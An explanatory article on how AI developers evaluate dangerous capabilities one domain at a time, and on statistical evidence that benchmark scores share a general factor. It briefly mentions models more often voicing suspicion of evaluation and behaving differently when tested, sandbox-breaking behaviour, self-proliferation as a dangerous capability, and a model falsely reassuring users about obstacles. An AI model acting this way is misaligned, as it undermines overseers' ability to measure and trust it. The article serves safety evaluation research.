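# Evaluating AI systems across many capabilities at once as general capability improves

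## What a capability evaluation is, and what testing one capability at a time assumes

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when someone tries to get its best work out of it. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these evaluations before they release a model. So do outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit research group. Most of the tests cover one capability domain at a time, such as biology, cybersecurity or software engineering. The stakes are highest when the same skill can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that can help a vaccine researcher plan an experiment may also be able to help someone make a pathogen.

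Developers commit in advance to how they will handle such skills in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each level is a capability threshold, the point in one domain at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. Developers publish the test results in a system card, a report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model.

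Scores in different domains tend to rise together as models improve, and researchers use the term "general capability" for what those scores have in common. Joint gains across domains cause problems for testing one domain at a time.

### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators start by choosing a harm or a skill. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists now needed to develop a novel weapon.

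Testing either ability directly would require building a weapon, so evaluators use substitute tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some recent examples from OpenAI. In one, the firm Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In another, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, because OpenAI thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. Evaluators also want questions whose answers were not in the training data. To test whether a model can predict experimental results, OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly.

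A test can turn out to be a poor proxy for the capability it is meant to measure. For example, Anthropic intends to retire a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would be biologically viable.

The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. Without it, a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or only that it refused to show it. For example, GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI supplies to approved life-science organisations, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra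 refused 29.2% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

To correct for refusals, OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a right answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6 this score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicative of its "High" capability level. The correction is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the model's capability than understate it, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. Access to tools can also affect scores. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's published result on another biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search in the original run, while the models it was compared with had no access to it.

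A score may simply be the share of correct answers, or it may compare the model with people. A common measure that does this is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

Whatever the unit, a score is evidence from which someone infers an ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that most AI evaluations make this inference without stating the theory behind it. Reporting a simple average amounts to adopting classical test theory, which comes from the testing of people and treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

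φ = θ + ε

The error has to average zero and be uncorrelated with the true score. AI systems violate this systematically, in Jo and Wilson's view, because small changes of wording or setting push their scores in a regular direction. They write the score on question i more realistically as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is the shift due to the phrasing xᵢ of the question, r is the shift due to settings h (such as how much randomness goes into each answer), and g is the shift due to context c (such as the standing instructions the model receives). Adding questions averages out ε but does not reduce r or g if the evaluator keeps the same settings and instructions throughout.

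The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which is awkward because scores are numbers and thresholds are mostly written in words. Developers have often used a rule-out test, one chosen so that failing it is evidence that a model is below the threshold. If making a novel weapon requires a skill that the model plainly lacks, the model is not yet dangerous in that way. Anthropic put part of its biology testing of Claude Opus 4.1 under the heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's name for its graded sets of safeguards. A model that passes has shown only one necessary skill and may lack the others, so the developer must either look for further evidence or act as though the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic took the second, more cautious course in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 records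 that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave help at the ASL-3 level, and it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards.

### One biology test from task to decision

Anthropic followed this whole process in a test it ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 with the company Dyno Therapeutics. The harm is CB-2, help with novel weapons. The stand-in skill is designing RNA, a chain-like molecule that cells use, among other things, to carry genetic instructions. Anthropic chose this skill because designing new biological sequences is an early step on many routes to harm, such as enhancing a pathogen or devising a toxin.

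The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what was measured. It has to predict the numbers for a second set, then propose new sequences that would score as high as possible. The sequences are unpublished. Dyno had already given the problem to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and up to one million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It made eight attempts.

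Dyno graded the model with the same rubric it had used for people. The prediction score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the sequences and the correct ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. The design score is the true value of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic compared the model's mean performance with the 75th percentile of human participants and with the best participant.

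Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both scores. It also passed the 90th percentile on prediction, where one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task.

In a second version of the test, Anthropic allowed 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the headline score is clearly not the most it can achieve. The time, tokens and information all changed at once, so the gain cannot be credited to any one of them. There is also no human comparison for this version.

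Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It had said from the outset that passing the RNA test was "necessary but insufficient", so the decision depended on people's judgement. Specialists in biology and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

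This evidence is weaker than the RNA scores. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts also worked with an earlier version of the model, without its safety training, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. The company acknowledged some uncertainty and applied the wider biological safeguards it had already adopted for the previous Mythos model.

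Anthropic reached the same verdict three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and again in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi approved of the November decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The complaint is fair, because once a model passes a rule-out test, readers of the system card can't tell from the scores where the threshold now is.

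### Where testing by separate danger came from

Testing AI systems for one danger at a time took its present shape in 2023. Evaluations at the time mostly measured things like bias, truthfulness and toxic language. In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a new class of tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They were from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

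The paper separates whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and running copies of itself). When the paper appeared, ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

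Developers soon built policies on the same plan. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Current system cards are still laid out this way. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, followed by separate headings for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

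Shevlane and colleagues saw the nine capabilities as connected and expected the most dangerous situations to combine several. When discussing what rival companies might learn from each other's results, they also said that scores on dangerous capabilities would often correlate with a model's overall capabilities.

### Four assumptions

Testing one domain at a time gives reliable warnings only if four things are true, at least roughly.

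One assumption is that evaluators can judge each domain separately, so that a biology test measures what matters for biological risk and progress in other domains doesn't change the conclusion. The RNA task already doesn't fit within one domain, since it requires machine-learning skill as well as biology. General improvement makes the assumption less reliable because it can increase a dangerous skill that nobody set out to train. For example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 had no specific training for cyber tasks and that any skill it had in them probably reflected general improvement.

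The test must also have room above the model's score. Shevlane and colleagues asked for a wide range of difficulty so that evaluators could follow a model's progress towards a danger threshold and keep using the test with stronger models. When many domains improve together, many tests can run out of room in the same period, which is called saturation. Anthropic no longer ran its automated tests of AI research skill for Mythos 5.1, because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. It also called its test of covert influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because that test appeared saturated.

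A third assumption is that a warning will come early enough for the developer to build and check safeguards before a model crosses the threshold. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models first and use the results to forecast those of the next training run, though they noted that some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes such forecasts much harder. If several domains advance at once, the warnings may arrive together, and the developer would then need all the safeguards at the same time. A single model can already need safeguards in several domains. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold in cybersecurity and its High thresholds both in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement.

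Finally, the method treats errors in different tests as largely independent. If three tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a real danger, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if a single fault causes every miss. Such a fault could come from the shared settings and instructions in Jo and Wilson's formula. It could also come from broad gains in capability, since a more capable model may be better at recognising tests of every kind and may behave differently in them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being under evaluation than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

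## Why scores in different domains rise together

Shevlane and colleagues expected a model's scores on dangerous capabilities to rise with its overall capability. Several groups have since measured how closely benchmark scores correlate, mostly using ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces their methods to psychology in 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a single underlying ability, general intelligence, which he labelled g.

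Scores in different domains are even more strongly correlated among AI models than among people. This is partly just because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and researchers disagree about what explains the rest.

### How to measure what scores have in common

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. For any pair of tests, they can compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, and close to 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other. A correlation matrix is a grid of the correlations for every pair of tests.

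Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, computed one for 591 language models on 12 tests. This is the part of it that covers four of the tests:

| | School maths problems | Mathematical knowledge | US history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
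| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses such a grid into a few numbers. The researcher first rescales each test so that its scores z have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean). PCA then finds the weights w that make the weighted sum of a model's K test scores

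y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

vary as much as possible between models, on condition that the squared weights add up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of all the components add up to K, so if the first has variance λ₁, its share of the total is λ₁/K.

For the four tests above, λ₁ is about 3.41, so the first component explains 85% of the variance. Its weights all lie between 0.47 and 0.52, so it is almost a plain average of the four scores. The second component explains about 10% and contrasts the two maths tests with the other two.

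The first component tends to explain a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, its share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, where K is the number of tests. With r = 0.5, the share is 63% for four tests but 53% for twenty, so shares from different studies are only roughly comparable. Even random scores produce a first component, so researchers use parallel analysis. They run the same calculation on random data of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than nearly all of the random ones.

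Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the correlations come from. In the simplest version, model m's rescaled score on test j is

z_mj = a_j g_m + e_mj

Here g_m is the model's position on the general factor, a_j is test j's loading (how strongly it depends on that factor), and e_mj is everything particular to that test, including error. If the e terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between tests i and j equals a_i × a_j, and a_j² is the share of test j's variance that comes from the general factor. PCA components, by contrast, mix what the tests share with what is particular to each.

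Neither method can show that anything inside the models corresponds to g. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it, and finding the first does not prove that the second exists.

### How strong the general factor is

In Ilić and Gignac's data, the correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. For people, the mean correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

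The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test battery, with nothing on spatial ability, and that this narrowness would inflate the general factor. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. Among the six tests with no more than 52 questions, the mean correlation was 0.63. The researchers had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as psychologists find in people, but that structure didn't fit the data, and they found only one extra factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

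Newer and harder tests show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The highest loading was 0.943, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The one-factor model implies a correlation of 0.72 between these two benchmarks, which is the product of their loadings.

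Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how strongly benchmark scores correlate within and across domains. It sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and computed rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If maths and coding were largely separate skills, the cross-category median should be much lower than the same-category median. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary and 15 in its account of the method. It required only five models in common for each pair, so some of the individual correlations are very uncertain.

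Epoch AI also ran a PCA on the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on all the leading benchmarks. That is less than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, but Epoch used different benchmarks and estimated many missing scores, each from the five closest matches in the data.

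The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The author couldn't interpret the pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five models with the highest scores on this component, which the post calls "Claudiness", were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current Claude models may not have the same profile.

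In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) cite this result as a limitation of their method, which gives each model a single capability number. They accept that one model may be better at coding and another at handling images, but found that the single number still predicted most benchmark scores well.

### A general factor plus something particular to each test

The most detailed comparison of possible structures is by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They used the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Their method was confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher fixes a structure in advance and checks how well it reproduces the correlations. They compared six:

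| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A single general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus one unrelated factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
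| The same, with the benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the observed ones, so lower is better. AUC measures how well the fitted structure distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in data it was not fitted to. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

A structure with six unrelated abilities predicts answers well but misses the correlations between benchmarks. A single general factor captures most of those correlations but misses what is specific to each benchmark. The most flexible structure fits best but predicts poorly, which suggests that it is overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure that does well on both fit and prediction, in which a model's performance on a benchmark is roughly the sum of a general factor, a factor specific to that benchmark, and noise. A structure in which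 the general factor acts through the separate abilities is almost as good.

They also shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The flexible ones still fitted well, so a good fit does not prove that a benchmark called "reasoning" measures a separate reasoning ability. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

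Hardy and colleagues then looked at what drives each factor. A tenfold increase in a model's parameters (its learned numbers) went with a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor, and this relationship was highly consistent. Size had almost no effect on most of the benchmark factors, the main exception being the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Size also made almost no difference to the factor specific to instruction-following, but models with a chat template, which usually indicates training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on it. In these models, then, the general factor largely measures size, while at least one specific skill comes from training aimed at it.

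Even when parallel analysis supports only one factor, the smaller differences between models can still be useful. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) predicted scores on each of 12 Artificial Analysis benchmarks from the other eleven. The data were from July 2026 and covered the 96 configurations with complete scores, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall.

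The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule and counted eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

The collections used by Ilić and Gignac, Haznitrama and colleagues, Hardy and colleagues, and Zhu contain no benchmark designed to measure help with weapons or cyberattacks, which is a larger gap for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities. It is reasonable to expect scores on such benchmarks to follow the general factor too, since they draw on scientific knowledge and coding, but these studies don't show it.

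### How release dates inflate the correlations

Two test scores can be highly correlated even if the skills behind them have nothing to do with each other. It is enough for both to rise over time. Suppose that a model's scores on two tests are

x = t + e₁ and y = t + e₂

where t is a trend that depends only on the release date, and e₁ and e₂ are independent residues, the amounts by which the model is above or below the trend on each test. The tests share only t, so their covariance (the variation they have in common) is the variance of t. If both residues have the same variance, the correlation is the trend's share of the total:

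r = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

Suppose the residues have a standard deviation σ_e of 8 points. If the models come from several years, the trend might have a standard deviation σ_t of 20 points, and the correlation is 400/464, or 0.86. If they all come from a few months, σ_t might be 5 points, and the correlation is 25/89, or 0.28. In both cases the correlation comes entirely from the trend, because the two skills are otherwise unrelated. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 88% of the variance in the sample spanning several years and 35% in the sample spanning a few months.

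Epoch warns that the correlations between benchmarks in its own data depend partly on which models were tested. Its scores for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. By contrast, its scores for the reading benchmark Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, so other tests are more likely to rank those models differently.

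One remedy is to fit a trend line over release date to each benchmark's scores, subtract it, and check whether models that score above the trend on one benchmark also do so on others. Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing the trends lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, and parallel analysis still supported one component.

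Zhu made the same adjustment for release date on the 96 configurations, where release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with a very large one. When Zhu used only one configuration per model, leaving 89, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Parallel analysis again found a single factor after the adjustment.

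In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used older open models, whose developers publish parameter counts. Zhu reports that Kearns removed the effect of model size, rather than date, and that the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

On this evidence, shared trends account for a substantial part of the general factor but not all of it. The rest may simply reflect model size. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and a small model tends to be worse at everything than a large one of the same date. Subtracting the date trend doesn't remove that difference. Zhu also tried removing the effect of training compute, for the 58 configurations with known figures, and got a smaller drop than from date alone (9.3 points against 16.5). Zhu attributes this to the overlap between date and compute, but with so few models the difference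 could easily be noise.

Later models have better data and training methods, so the trend contains real progress, as Zhu points out. An evaluator should keep the trend when asking whether next year's models will be better in every domain, but remove it when using a model's coding score to estimate its biology score relative to its rivals.

### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. During the peak, the leading developers all took much the same approach, training larger models on more data. In late 2024 they began releasing reasoning models, which spend computing time working through a problem before they answer. Krakauer ran a separate principal component analysis on the models from each period, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding. The first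 component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024 and 64% after that.

The last figure comes from four models and the first from eight. Krakauer says that the final period can't be tested statistically, because four models on four benchmarks leave no spare data. Saturation is another possible cause. Once most models are near the top of a test, their scores hardly vary, and the test's correlation with other tests tends to fall even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

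Krakauer gives more weight to a comparison that uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period. In that comparison, the share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second, before reasoning models arrived. He rules out release dates as the cause because the models within each period were released so close together. But the first period lasted thirteen months and the second only six. By the formula above, a shorter period should give a lower correlation even if the relationship between skills is constant, so we should expect some of this fall anyway.

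He also reports that after subtracting the first component, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the mean correlation was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs beneath the general factor, such as between knowledge and code. The mean is not evidence of trade-offs, because all five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero once it is removed. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive may still be informative. The correlation was 0.59 between competition maths and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school maths and coding, which may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

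The meaning of a component also depends on which tests and models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) compares two coding benchmarks task by task. In SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the first component explains 50.5% of the variance and is almost identical to the overall success rate. The second explains 7.3% and distinguishes pre-2025 systems from later ones with high accuracy, which the paper attributes to a change in how systems navigate a codebase. In BigCodeBench, the first component explains only 16.5% of the variance.

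More recent data make a collapse of the general factor unlikely. In Zhu's snapshot from July 2026, well into the period of reasoning models, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch's post on Claudiness offers a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general factor. In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only improve the model by raising that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, abilities are separate, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of the work at once.

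Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at a range of language tasks.

The explanation may be a mixture. Psychologists have had the same argument about people, and Krakauer describes an alternative to Spearman's g that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Thomson argued that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. For a language model, the shared abilities might include following long instructions, keeping track of a plan or writing a short program. Training one of them would improve every task that uses it and no others.

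The explanations lead to different predictions about a domain that nobody has trained for or tested, such as diagnosing faults in ships' engines. If there is one deep ability, each new model with a higher general score should also be better at diagnosing these faults, and an evaluator could estimate by how much. If abilities are separate, performance should stay about the same until a developer buys suitable training data, and then jump. If Thomson is right, performance should improve to the extent that the task uses skills developers are already training.

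Epoch proposes testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that models have not seen in training, follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks count as unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: finding the missing piece in a pattern, keeping track of which boxes have been searched, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, which is evidence for a deep ability or a large overlap. But the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation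 of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and weak vision could explain the low correlation. The original tests are also decades old, so the models' training data may well have included material about them.

The rest of the evidence is just as mixed. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also supports this view, since they would have less reason to buy it if everything improved together, though Epoch notes that this training might improve other skills too. The instruction-following result from Hardy and colleagues also fits the contingent view. Their finding that model size raises the general factor fits the deep view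 better, as does Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 gained its cyber skills without specific training for them.

A controlled experiment would be stronger evidence than any of this. A developer could give one copy of a model extra training in a single domain, leave another copy alone, and compare their scores in domains far from that one. Public leaderboards can't substitute for this experiment because the models on them differ in size, data and training methods all at once.

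If the deep view is right, ordinary benchmarks can warn of gains in other domains. A jump in maths and coding scores would be a reason to expect a jump in biology or hacking, including in dangerous skills that have no good test. Developers would also find it hard to improve the useful skills without improving the dangerous ones. If the contingent view is right, a high general score is weak evidence about a domain that nobody has measured, so evaluators would need a separate test for each danger. They would also have to watch what training data developers are buying, because a targeted investment could take a model past a capability threshold while barely moving its average score.

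The two views often lead to the same forecast. Epoch expects broad improvement to continue even in the contingent world, as long as growth and investment pay for it. Biology and software security both have paying customers, and OpenAI already supplies a model to life-science organisations, so skills in those domains should keep rising on either view. The views differ most over abilities that nobody wants to buy, such as self-proliferation, which is on Shevlane and colleagues' list. If there is a single deep ability, self-proliferation will improve with everything else. If not, it will improve only to the extent that it relies on skills developers do pay for, such as operating computers for hours without help.

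## Combining many scores into an index or a profile

Because scores in different domains share a general factor, one number per model can summarise much of a large table of results. An average can serve as that number, provided every model has been tested on the same benchmarks. But evaluators tend to stop running a benchmark once the best models do well on it, and they rarely run new benchmarks on old models. A strong model tested only on hard benchmarks can therefore have a lower average than a weak model tested only on easy ones.

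A capability index gets around this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability. The main example is the ECI, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded. A capability profile uses similar mathematics but gives each model a separate number for each dimension of ability.

### From a score to an ability

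Both methods build on item response models, which psychologists use to analyse exams. An "item" is a single question. In the standard form, which *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) sets out for language models, the probability that model m answers question x correctly is

P = σ(α_x(θ_m − δ_x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success, because σ(0) = 0.5.

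For many benchmarks, Epoch has only the overall score and not the answers to individual questions. It therefore treats each benchmark as if it were one large question:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is now the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability, except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for a model.

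The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and the test is very good at separating models near that level but useless for others. If their difficulty varies widely, the slope is shallow, and the test covers a wide range of models but gives noisier results because it has few questions at each level.

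Rearranging the formula shows how to get from a score s back to an ability:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. Dividing it by the slope gives the distance between the model and the benchmark.

As an invented example, take three benchmarks that all have a slope of 0.15:

| Benchmark's difficulty | Expected score for a model at 150 | Expected score for a model at 160 |
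|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 145 | 68% | 90% |
| 165 | 10% | 32% |

The ten extra points multiply the odds of success by e^1.5, or about 4.5, on every benchmark. The score barely rises on the easiest one, because the model at 150 was already near the maximum. On the other two, it rises by more than 20 percentage points.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose that model A has taken only the benchmark at 120, model C has taken only the one at 145, and model B has taken both. An evaluator who knows the slopes, but not yet the difficulties, can still compare A with C:

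1. A scores 68% on the easier benchmark. Its log-odds are 0.75, and 0.75/0.15 = 5, so A is 5 points above that benchmark.
2. B scores 90% on the easier benchmark and 18% on the harder one, so it is 15 points above the first and 10 below the second. The harder benchmark must therefore be 25 points harder.
3. C scores 82% on the harder benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that one and 35 above the easier one.
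4. C is therefore 30 points more capable than A.

Overlaps also determine the slopes. If two models both have scores on the same two benchmarks, the distance between the models is the same for both, so any difference in the log-odds gap between the benchmarks must come from the slopes.

Real scores contain errors, and a long chain of such steps would accumulate them. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated everything at once. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimise the sum of

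(observed score − σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)))²

over every score in the table, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. They left out models with three scores or fewer, and Epoch still requires at least four.

The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because few models do well on them, which leaves most of the data on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

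### Where 130 and 150 come from

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65.

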